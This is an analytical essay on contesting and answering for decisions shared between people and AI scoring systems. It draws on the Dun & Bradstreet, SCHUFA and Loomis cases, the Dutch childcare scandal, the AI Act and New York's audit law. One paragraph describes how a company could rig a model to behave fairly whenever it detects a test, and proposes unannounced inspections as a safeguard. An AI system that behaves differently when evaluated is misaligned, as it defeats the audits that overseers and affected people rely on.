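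If the doctor knows only the system's track record, she can do no better than defer every time, so the system might as well decide without her. She adds something if she also knows the system's limits. Fok and Weld use the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail in snow, where experienced photographers override it. Similarly, a hospital could tell its doctors that the developers tested a prognosis model on few patients with kidney transplants. The doctor still couldn't verify the 70% figure, but she would know when to give it less weight.

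The hospital must also keep testing the model, because its own patients may differ from the developers' test group. If it follows 100 patients with a predicted risk of about 70% and only 40 die within the year, the model probably overstates the risk. This check can mislead, since doctors may have saved some patients by treating them more intensively after seeing the prediction. A court can't run the same check on detained defendants, because it can't observe what they would have done if released.

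A validation record, stated limits and monitoring can therefore replace checking the recommendation when outcomes become known and the only alternative is a worse prediction. Benefit claims seldom meet these conditions because they usually depend on facts an officer can look up, such as whether a claimant earns too much or whether her clinic treated her in March. An agency that turns those facts into a score of 80 makes them hard to check, and the model's accuracy on other people's claims is a poor reason not to open her file.

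## Whether the person affected can challenge the decision

An officer who reviews a file can find only the errors visible in it. If a clinic never sent its records, or a lender copied an old salary, the documents may still be consistent with each other, and the affected person may be the only one who knows something is wrong. The decision is contestable only if that person can prove the mistake and have the decision reversed.

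### One refused loan

A lender refuses an applicant because its records show an income of 900 a month, and truthfully tells her that it would have approved the loan at 1,200. If she does earn 900, this explanation gives her recourse, because she can look for better-paid work and apply again. But if she earns 1,300 and the 900 comes from a job she left last spring, she needs the lender to accept her payslips, correct the figure and decide again, rather than advice on raising her income.

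A lender that offers recourse treats its refusal as correct and tells the applicant what to change to be approved later, whereas contestability lets her try to get the refusal overturned. If the lender offered only recourse and had refused her because it recorded her income as too low, she might spend a year trying to reach an income she already had.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* adds that recourse is usually cooperative, while contestation is usually adversarial. A lender has little to lose from telling an applicant how to qualify, but it has some reason to hide errors, because an applicant who finds one may stop trusting it or bring a legal claim. Recourse and contestation also require different facts. Advice on qualifying has to concern things people can change, such as savings, while many grounds for a challenge concern things they can't, such as age or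 race. One explanation is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes.

The paper distinguishes evidence strong enough to make an institution review a decision from evidence strong enough to overturn it, and defines contestability by the lower standard. That standard is reasonable for an explanation but too weak for an institution, which could meet it by reopening every case without ever changing a decision.

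### Contestability as reversal

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* gives contestability a formal definition based on reversal. Suppose a lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above a threshold τ. Three answers can then differ:

- what the outcome would justify: approve if she would in fact repay
- what her true circumstances justify: approve if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the real chance that someone with her features x repays
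- what the lender did: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the information on file

The paper calls a decision normatively contestable if it is wrong about whether the applicant would repay, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the decision her true circumstances justify. In the loan example, suppose the approval threshold τ is 0.7, and the model estimates a 0.55 chance of repayment at her recorded income of 900 and 0.85 at her true income of 1,300. Correcting the income turns the refusal into an approval, and the lender can't object without doubting its own model.

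These definitions leave out the loan officer. If she has the final say, correcting the applicant's income changes the recommendation but may not reverse the refusal. The applicant can challenge the officer's own reasons only if the officer recorded them.

### What an explanation can prove

Suppose LIME shows the applicant that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chance of approval, which seems absurd to her. The paper proves that even if her intuition is right and LIME's formula fits the model well, the conflict shows only that the model's estimate is wrong for somebody similar to her. To challenge her own decision, she needs to show that the estimate is wrong for her.

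A counterfactual can show slightly more. If it reveals that the lender would have approved an almost identical applicant, and both deserve the same answer, one of the answers is wrong. But the wrong one may be the approval, and since most models make mistakes somewhere, the lender can concede that one answer is wrong and still keep the refusal. The two applicants may also deserve different answers, as when a lender properly refuses someone aged 17 and accepts someone aged 18. The result is similar for Anchors, a method that looks for a rule that almost always determines the model's answer in similar cases.

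The exception is when the decision rests on a ground that the rules forbid. *Counterfactual Explanations* gives the example "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview", which a rejected applicant could use at once. But the employer may not provide that explanation, because many counterfactuals are true of the same rejection, including "if you had a PhD", and the employer can choose one that doesn't reveal the forbidden ground. This is known as explanation hacking. Checking for forbidden grounds is laborious because combinations of features also need testing. A model may favour neither white applicants nor men in general and still favour white men. Counting each feature on its own, there are seven combinations to test with three forbidden features and 1,023 with ten.

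Wrong data raises the same problem. The letter that named the 1,200 threshold let the applicant spot the error because she knew her own pay. If it had said only that she would have got the loan with no recent defaults, she would not have learned about the incorrect 900 figure. Both papers propose showing people the information on file and letting them correct it.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* counts incorrect data as one of three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker to reverse a decision. Another is evidence about something the model ignored. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations*, a model predicts that a vegan man has a high risk of chronic fatigue, which is plausible because vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassaemia, a condition in which people tend to have too much iron, so the pattern doesn't fit him. The same would be true of the invented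 benefit claimant if she had a letter from her clinic admitting that it never sent her files. A model with a fixed list of inputs can't take the letter into account, but an officer can. This is one advantage of keeping a person in the decision, provided the claimant knows that the missing files counted against her.

The remaining kind is disagreement between models. Developers can usually build many models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. If 70 of 100 such models would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve her, at least 30 of them are wrong about her, whichever answer is right. The paper proposes that lenders report this split. The split doesn't show which answer is right, so it seems a good reason for a person to review the case but a weak reason to grant the loan.

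### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

European data protection law gives people the right to contest decisions that software makes alone. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice considered what they are entitled to learn before doing so. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had scored her automatically, and the score indicated that she couldn't be relied on to pay.

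The company told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Austria's data protection authority ordered it to explain more. The company went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It still gave her no more information, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, refused to act because it thought she already had enough.

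CK then went to a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to work out what information the company owed her. The expert's list included the data the company had processed, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check these, the company would also have to disclose the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The court also noticed that the information CK had received described her credit standing as very good, although the company's actual assessment had led the operator to refuse her. The court referred the case to the EU Court.

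Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice held that this is a genuine right to an explanation, and that its main purpose is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. The company must explain, concisely and clearly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, so that they can tell which of their data it used. If its actual assessment differed from the one it described to them, it must explain the difference.

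To meet this requirement, an explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. A company also can't excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated to explain. For credit scoring, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result.

That suggestion is a counterfactual, with the weaknesses described above. A company might comply by choosing a change that reveals nothing. But the Court also pointed out that the same article separately entitles people to see their personal data and check that they are correct. The applicant whose salary record was outdated could use this right to find the 900, even if a loan officer had made the final decision.

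She would still be unable to check whether the explanation was true. The Vienna court had worried that a right to information means little if a company can supply false information. The Court did not require the company to give CK the list of other people's scores, which would have let her test its account. She noticed the contradiction only because she had been refused despite a very good score. If the company had given a false explanation that was consistent with the refusal, she would have had no contradiction to notice.

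The judgment is firmer on trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to information when disclosure would reveal a business secret. The Court ruled out this blanket exclusion because the interests must be weighed in each case. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which can limit what the person sees but cannot withhold everything. This protection depends on an authority with the time and skill to examine the model, however, and the Vienna court had needed an expert.

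The case also lasted longer than most people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract. The EU Court's decision came more than five years after the Austrian ruling in CK's favour, and it sent the case back to Vienna.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The Court's ruling covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court had held in its earlier SCHUFA judgment that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. When an officer actually weighs the score against other factors, the right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h) may not apply.

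Article 86 of the AI Act is better suited to shared decisions, because it applies whether or not a person has the final say. It covers most of the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, law enforcement, migration, the administration of justice and access to essential services (which covers benefits and credit scoring). It doesn't cover software that counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. A benefits claimant may therefore have a right to an explanation that a patient doesn't have, even if the patient's doctor relied just as heavily on software.

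The article promises an explanation but not a correction or a reversal, which the person has to seek under other laws.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act and delayed many of its rules. The final text (Council of the European Union, 2026) moves the start of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The reason given in its recital on dates is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 86 is in a later chapter, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) does not list it among the provisions whose dates moved. The rest of the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, so the right in Article 86 appears to be in force already.

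The delayed sections contain the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so an organisation might argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. A claimant could answer that the article refers directly to the list in Annex III. The delayed sections also contain the duties to document a system and keep records of its operation, so until those duties start, an organisation may owe an explanation without having had to keep the records that would make that explanation reliable.

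### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit whether a person or a model made the decision, so the rule avoids the European difficulty over shared decisions. The reasons must be the real ones but can be very short. Under the rule's official interpretation, a lender doesn't need to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may say only "length of residence".

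In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued circulars applying lenders' duty to give specific reasons to decisions made with AI. The 2022 circular states that using a complex model doesn't excuse lenders from this duty. The 2023 circular states that they can't tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one. Circulars only interpret the law, so withdrawing them wouldn't remove the duty, which comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation under it. Lenders could, however, infer from a withdrawal how strictly the regulator intends to enforce the duty.

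The three regimes would tell the applicant with the wrong income different things:

| Rule | Decisions covered | What she would learn |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | For the logic: decisions by software alone. For her own data: any decision | The recorded income of 900 and, if software decided alone, how the lender used it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on most systems in Annex III | That a score played a part, and probably that income mattered |
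| US credit notice | Refusals of credit, however made | "Income insufficient", possibly without the figure of 900 |

The general right to see her data, which isn't specific to AI, would help her most. The American notice might even mislead her, because someone who earns 1,300 could read "income insufficient" and conclude that 1,300 wasn't enough. Another US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets people dispute errors in their credit reports. This helps when a report lists someone else's debt, but an income that the lender copied wrongly may never appear in the report.

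### Evidence that people can test

All of these rules let the institution choose what to tell people. In the preprint *Beyond Explanation*, independent researcher Stewart (2026) argues that disclosure addresses only one of five ways a challenge can fail. People may not know the reason for a decision. They may know it but be unable to check it, or have proof but nowhere to take it. An appeal body may have no standards for judging the case, and the record may stay uncorrected even after someone wins.

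Stewart focuses on people who know the reason for a decision but can't check it. A loan applicant who learns that her debt is too high relative to her income can't confirm that the lender calculated the ratio correctly, compare herself with similar applicants, or find out whether a correction would change the decision.

Of 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, 120 had finished. In 109 of these, the people affected had obtained some evidence about the system, such as its inputs or a pattern in its results, and 101 of them succeeded. Only one of the 11 without such evidence did. The quality of the institution's explanation seemed to make no difference. Among people with evidence, the success rate was 94% both with a detailed explanation and with none. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

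These figures are weak support for the idea that access to evidence makes people win. Stewart acknowledges that strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to succeed, and that lawyers turn down cases they can't prove. Stewart also coded every case alone and, in borderline cases, recorded people as having partial access to evidence if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People who can make such a claim will usually have a better case anyway. Two of the paper's tables also give different counts, 10 and 12, for the people without evidence who lost.

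People with detailed evidence about an algorithm can still lose a legal challenge if the law protects the company that runs it. In six cases against online platforms, the people who sued had examined the recommendation algorithms in detail, but lost because Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from liability for what users post.

The stronger part of Stewart's argument is about fairness and doesn't depend on statistics. A challenge should fail because the evidence is against it, not because the person couldn't see the evidence. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected to the use of a COMPAS risk score at his sentencing. According to Stewart, the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that the tool's opacity was a serious problem but still upheld its use. Loomis could not check how the tool had weighted the facts about him.

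Stewart proposes a right to test the model, called counterfactual interrogation. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could request access to a test version of the model that had assessed her. She could change the inputs up to 50 times and see the resulting scores, but not the model's workings. In Stewart's example, hiring software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. This gives her grounds for an appeal in which the employer must justify the difference, though it doesn't get her the job.

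Letting affected people query the model differs from giving them a counterfactual explanation because they, not the institution, choose which changes to test. *Counterfactual Explanations* proposes something similar, and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* argues that people should be able to query the model and that the GDPR may already entitle them to do so. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment gives that reading limited support, since the Court allowed a company to describe the effect of different data instead of letting people test it themselves.

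An employer might reply that a person made the decision and the score was only advice. Stewart answers that if the score influenced the person, the employer must explain why the score changed with the graduation year, and if the score had no influence, the employer should explain why it uses the software. A third possibility is that a manager considered the score but would have rejected Maria anyway. The employer should then be able to point to reasons the manager recorded at the time.

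In the benefit claim, the claimant could use a test of this kind by asking for a score with complete medical records. The score might fall from 80 to 45, below the level at which the system recommends refusal. She would then know that the gap in her records had changed the recommendation, and that she needed to prove she was ill in the missing months. The test would not prove this, so she would still need the clinic's records and an officer willing to read them.

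### Secrecy, gaming, cost and time

Secrecy is a weaker objection to letting people test a model than to disclosing its formula, because the person testing it sees only scores. But with enough queries, an outsider could reconstruct the model or infer private information about the people whose data trained it. Limiting queries reduces this risk, but it also reduces the person's chance of finding the error. Fifty queries are plenty for someone who suspects that her graduation year affected her score, but very few for someone with no idea what went wrong. For fraud detection, where some secrecy is justified, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests.

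Applicants can also game a system in ways that look honest. If people learn that a model favors a certain kind of savings account, they may open one without becoming more likely to repay. *Counterfactual Explanations* notes that people who are already privileged find this easier, so openness could widen inequality. How serious this is depends on how easily applicants can change or fake the inputs. They can easily open an account, but they can't invent a medical history that the agency checks with the clinic. If disclosing how a model works would let people game it, the model probably relies on poor signals.

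A company could also cheat by making its model behave fairly whenever it detected a test, much as carmakers have cheated on emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced inspections and compulsory records of any difference between how a system operates in tests and in normal use. Without these safeguards, a person's own test could make a biased system look fair.

Stewart argues that the cost would be modest because few people would use the right. Americans file about 8 million credit report disputes a year, equivalent to 4% of the 200 million people who use credit, and each costs $5 to $10 to handle. The comparison is too generous because most of those 200 million people haven't just been refused something. Suppose an agency refuses 50,000 claims a year, a fifth of the claimants ask for a test, and each request costs 50 euros, the top of Stewart's range for European data requests. The agency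 would pay 500,000 euros before any officer reconsidered a claim. That may still be worth paying, given what a wrong refusal costs a claimant. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* argues that if an institution can't afford to let people challenge its automated decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate them.

The hardest objection is that the people these rights are meant to help may be unable to use them. Someone who has just lost her income may have children to look after, poor health and no experience of forms, let alone of testing a model. *Counterfactual Explanations* compares her to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows the details of her life but not which ones matter. A good doctor asks the right questions, so the paper adopts Vredenburgh's idea of expert advisers who would ask them for her. People would still need advisers even if they had more information. In the British regulator's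 credit experiment, people who saw the exact decision rule were less likely to challenge a refusal that ignored a large income.

Stewart accepts much of this. In US housing, trained testers rather than people looking for a home have usually carried out the tests that expose discrimination. Under the proposal, a standard set of 10 to 15 tests would therefore run automatically on request, and the person affected would receive a plain-language report. Publicly funded services would help with harder cases. She would only have to request the tests and read the report, but some people can't do even that, and standard tests can't cover a fact that only she knows, such as the clinic's failure to send her files.

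The easiest protection is to check people's information with them before deciding. *Counterfactual Explanations* suggests that a bank ask applicants whether the information it holds about them is correct and up to date. A benefit agency could do the same by writing to the claimant, "We have no medical records for you from March to June. Is that right?" The claimant could answer by phone, and the question reveals nothing about the model that anyone could exploit. Asking wouldn't uncover a discriminatory model or an unreasonable rule, but it would reach people who will never appeal, in time for an officer to act on their answers.

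## Who answers for the decision, and how principles, mechanisms and rules connect

Suppose the benefit agency asks the claimant about the missing months, she replies that her clinic never sent the files, and the officer refuses the claim anyway. Answerability requires an identified person or body to account for the refusal and to correct it if a reviewer finds it wrong. Unlike contestability, answerability doesn't depend on the affected person taking action. If the claimant is too ill to appeal, an inspector can still ask the officer to defend the refusal.

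When people and software share a decision, everyone involved can truthfully point to someone else's part in it. An officer can say that she followed the recommendation, the supplier that it only sold the system, and the managers that they left every officer free to disagree with the recommendation. To find out who should answer for the decision, a reviewer has to ask whether the officer was really involved in making it, because her formal power to decide proves very little.

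### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely consumers are to repay. A lender turned down a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but claimed that the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

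That last point mattered because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself a decision, not mere preparation for one, where the score plays a determining role in granting credit. The banks were formally free to lend anyway, but the German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led them to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". As a Verfassungsblog (2023) commentary points out, the score counted as a decision because of this factual finding about how banks behave.

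The Court also worried about a gap in protection that could leave OQ without an explanation. If only the bank had made the decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it lacked the information. Under the Court's reading, such scoring is prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract, a national law with safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

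The judgment suggests a good way to test whether a person's involvement is real, by looking at what deciders do with scores across many cases. But how often officers agree with the system doesn't show whether they checked the files. Officers who check every file and find the model right 97 times in 100 agree with it as often as officers who accept 97 in 100 recommendations unread. The Court didn't need to distinguish these groups because it was asking how the score affected the applicant. An agency that wants its officers to answer for refusals does need to, which requires some record of what they checked.

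In its argument about the gap, the Court also assumed that one company produced the score and another used it. A bank that scores its own applicants already has the information. The judgment therefore gives less guidance on the invented benefit claim, in which the agency runs the model itself.

### Considering a score and relying on it

Wisconsin prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included three COMPAS risk scores, all high on a scale of one to ten, and a warning that they weren't intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community and gave this as one of his reasons for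 ruling out probation. He imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years of initial confinement.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he couldn't check his COMPAS scores because Northpointe kept the formula secret. The state's supreme court upheld his sentence, replying that he had seen the scores, along with 21 questions and answers about matters such as his previous arrests, and could have disputed any wrong answers. Checking the answers can catch wrong data but not a bad formula. An expert witness for Loomis had testified that judges didn't know whether COMPAS compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

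The court did limit how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may a score be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores must now warn judges that:

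- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- nobody had yet completed a study validating the tool for Wisconsin's population
- the developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

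The judge who sentenced Loomis hadn't known of these cautions. The supreme court let the sentence stand largely because the judge said at a later hearing that it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. This is weak evidence, since he was defending his own sentence and had listed the risk scores among his reasons at sentencing. But he had also cited the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he wouldn't have challenged the same sentence if the judge hadn't mentioned COMPAS. The EU Court's approach is easier to check from outside, because it depends on how lenders generally behave and not on what one decision-maker says he would have done.

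Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider a COMPAS score but not rely on it, because reliance would violate due process. The distinction is sensible, but a judge who relied on the score can still write "I considered the score." Justice Abrahamson would have gone further and required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, which would give an appeal court something to examine. She also reported that the justices got few answers when they asked at the hearing how COMPAS worked. The court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief on the subject.

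The judge was answerable for the sentence, because a higher court could have overturned it. It is much harder to say who answered for the score. The Department of Corrections had chosen COMPAS for the whole state in 2012, and four years later there was still no completed validation study for Wisconsin. The warnings disclose this failure to judges but don't require anyone to fix it.

### Reviewing a file without knowing why it was flagged

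The Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the scores as measuring the risk that an application was inaccurate. According to a newsletter from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had a second nationality. Officials reviewed the high-risk files by hand, reportedly without being told why the model had flagged them.

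A review like this gives the official only a reason to be suspicious, even though it looks like a safeguard. She can search the file for a mistake, and a long enough file will often contain one. She doesn't know that the applicant's second nationality contributed to the flag, so she can't dismiss the flag on that ground. If an attribution had listed the second nationality, any official could have objected.

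Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Most came from low-income families, and people from ethnic minorities were disproportionately affected. The scandal brought down the government. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros for how it processed data on dual nationality.

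Someone at the highest level did answer in the end, but neither a resignation nor a fine reopens any parent's file, and a tax office pays its fines with public money. Oversight bodies also need enough staff to hold others to account. The authority that imposed the fine had earlier said that it lacked the staff to finish its investigation in time to issue one.

Governments still use systems of this kind. Amnesty International (2026) cites risk profiling in Danish benefit fraud investigations and French residence permit applications, and gives lawyers, judges and civil servants arguments for contesting it.

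### What the AI Act asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse the output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

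Article 14 would probably have caught the problem in the Dutch case, because officials who didn't know why a file had a high score could hardly have interpreted the score correctly. But the article only deals with what overseers are able to do, so an officer could meet every condition and still accept forty recommendations in a morning without opening a file. Telling her about over-reliance may not help much, since the physicians who had AI training still followed a model's wrong advice. The EU has also postponed the part of the Act that contains these articles, until December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit.

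The three cases and the Act suggest that, to be really involved, the decider needs the authority to depart from the recommendation, some idea of why the system made it, and the time and material to look beyond it. What she finds must also be able to change her decision. A judge who would pass the same sentence whatever the score is really deciding, though it is then unclear why he needs the score.

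### Evidence, rule and authority

None of this is visible later unless someone records it at the time. Brandes observes that organisations usually keep a decision's inputs and outcome, but less often the step in between. He calls a record sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see how far it may be relied on, derive it again (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it.

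He reaches ten questions that a record must answer by a removal test. Take a record that answers the other nine, leave one question unanswered, and see whether the reader can still do all four things. Three of the items do most of the work in a shared decision. For the benefit claim, the record would contain:

- the evidence, meaning the score of 80 and the version of the model that produced it, the earnings record, the months without medical records, and any call the officer made to the clinic
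- the rule, meaning the condition of entitlement that the officer found the claimant didn't meet, and the threshold of 60 that produced the recommendation
- the authority, meaning the officer's post and power to decide such claims, and who approved the threshold

The record also needs to state its limits, because people read official labels too broadly. In one of Brandes's examples, "accepted" comes to mean "true". The Dutch case was worse, because a score for the risk of an inaccurate application ended in accusations of fraud. An entry such as "refused for lack of medical evidence; no finding of dishonesty" would make this kind of misreading harder.

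Brandes developed these questions for things like images and dataset labels and tested them mainly on records he had invented, so applying them to a benefit claim is an extension. The tests also show that software can verify little. He made 164 defective versions of three records and ran them through the automatic check for a record format he had designed earlier. The check rejected every version missing a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose fields for the claim, the rule, the limits and the route of challenge were present but empty.

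No automatic check can catch a complete, well-written falsehood. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some said colleagues had adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. He also cites work by Zhao and colleagues showing that a record written only by the party under review can't establish that nothing is missing. An agency could reduce this problem by having its software log which documents the officer opened, and by sending the claimant a copy of the record, since she would notice at once if the letter from her clinic wasn't listed.

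A record of one decision leaves out the choices made before it. Cobbe, Lee and Singh, whom Brandes discusses, want organisations to keep records of how they commissioned a system, built the model, used it and investigated problems. In Loomis's case, a perfect record of the sentencing would not have shown why Wisconsin chose a tool it hadn't validated.

### One principle at three levels

Answerability requires more than good paperwork, because a record is useful only if somebody must keep it and somebody else may read it. It helps to separate principles, mechanisms and institutional rules. A principle states what should be true of decisions, for example that people can challenge them. A mechanism is a working tool or procedure that makes this possible. An institutional rule requires particular people to use the mechanism and sets time limits and consequences.

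Suppose the claimant wants to challenge her refusal. The agency has three mechanisms, each of which depends on a rule: a log of what the officer saw, a query tool that shows her the score she would have had with complete medical records, and an appeal channel where she can send the clinic's letter.

| Mechanism | Rule that makes it effective | What happens without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The agency must keep it until every deadline for appeal has passed | The agency deletes it after 30 days, while she has 60 days to appeal |
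| Query tool | If the recommendation changes, someone must review the case | She shows that the gap changed the recommendation, and nobody has to act |
| Appeal channel | A reviewer who didn't make the decision must reply by a deadline and can reverse it | She gets a polite reply, or wins after a year without income |

The rules in turn depend on the mechanisms. Without a log, a reviewer with full power to reverse the refusal has only the officer's memory of her reasons to go on. A right to an answer within 30 days is worth little if the answer repeats the first letter because nobody kept any other record.

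Sanctions are the hardest part to design. The Dutch case suggests that a fine does little to a public body. One alternative is to let an appeal succeed automatically if the agency misses the deadline, which hurts the agency directly and helps the person it has kept waiting. But an overworked agency might then reject appeals in a hurry, so the rule would also need to require a reply that addresses the person's evidence. Even a court order may not be enough, as CK found when the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling in her favour.

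### Principles in abundance

Researchers have proposed many principles for designing explanations of AI. In *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2026) searched for papers that proposed principles for designing explanations around the people who use them. They kept 35 of 414 papers and found 330 principles, which they sorted into 43 codes and four broad areas, though their method section gives the number extracted as 246. The search covered only papers from before November 2023, so the total has probably grown.

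Many of these principles repeat one another. Hughes and colleagues give the example of two papers that both recommend traceable explanations, though the later one doesn't cite the earlier. Researchers may have reached the same conclusion independently, which would be encouraging. But a hospital that adopted all 43 kinds of advice would still have to decide who keeps the trace, for how long, and who may demand to see it.

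### New York's audits and Canada's register

New York City's Local Law 144, binding since 2023, forbids employers to use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and, according to *Pramana* (2026), notify candidates ten business days in advance. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). The law is meant to cover shared decisions as well as automated ones, since its definition, quoted in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), includes tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion.

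The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 30 divided by 50, or 0.6. That figure could alert a regulator to a serious problem, but it doesn't show whether a particular woman among the 70 rejected was one of the 20 who might have been selected at the men's rate or one of the 50 who would have been rejected anyway. *Pramana* argues that to contest a rejection she needs evidence about her own case, including what the system claimed about her and on what basis. The paper promotes a system that would store such evidence, but its criticism of the audit is correct.

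The rules also leave much to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole process in which an employer uses it. This matters in shared decisions because a tool might rank men and women equally while recruiters follow its advice more readily when it recommends a man. An audit of the tool alone would miss this bias.

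*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months. The count may be low because few employers used such tools, many decided that theirs didn't substantially assist anyone, or some ignored the law.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) analysed the complete public register of AI systems used by Canada's federal government and found omissions, especially about discretion, uncertainty and dependence on infrastructure. The omission of discretion is serious for shared decisions, because a reader can't tell whether staff are really deciding unless an entry makes clear how far they may depart from a system's output. The study argues that registers shape who and what people can hold accountable, so counting how much they disclose isn't enough.

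In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) distinguish a duty that binds an agency from a right that an affected person can invoke. They ask four questions of any instrument: who is affected, what harm it tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the harm. New York's audits help answer the first two. Canada's register tells the public which systems exist, but a study that Gaikwad and colleagues cite describes it as visibility without contestability. Neither arrangement gives the rejected candidate or refused applicant access to a person who can reverse the decision.

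Local Law 144 therefore sets a rule but gives the individual no mechanism. The register is a mechanism, but no rule lets her act on what she reads there. Arguably, neither was meant to handle individual complaints, and other laws do. A candidate who suspects discrimination can sue under federal law, but she would start with very little evidence about how the tool had treated her.

Governments can also drop rules while keeping the mechanisms around them. In 2024 the US federal government told its agencies to notify people when AI was used, offer them an opt-out, and provide human review and appeals. Gaikwad and colleagues report that the April 2025 replacement kept appeals, human oversight and the inventories of AI systems, but dropped notice and the opt-out. People can still appeal, but may not know that AI played a part they could challenge.

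Gaikwad and colleagues found a similar pattern in North Carolina, where they interviewed nine members of the state's AI council and examined 49 policy documents from 19 states. Under a state framework, agencies are to notify people whom AI may affect, but this creates no enforceable right. They warn of "legitimacy before protection", in which inventories and published plans win public trust before people have a binding procedure for challenging decisions. They present this as a hypothesis to test. It resembles the case of the agency whose kind but false letters reduced complaints, although a government that publishes an inventory first and adds rights later may be acting in good faith.

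### A proposed loop between the levels

Herrera, García and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Explainers*, propose connecting the levels through the explanation itself. In their "explain, feedback, update, govern" loop, an AI system would explain a result, take feedback, update, and pass problems to people with governing responsibilities. The explanation would vary with the recipient's role, and the system would log the exchanges for auditors to examine.

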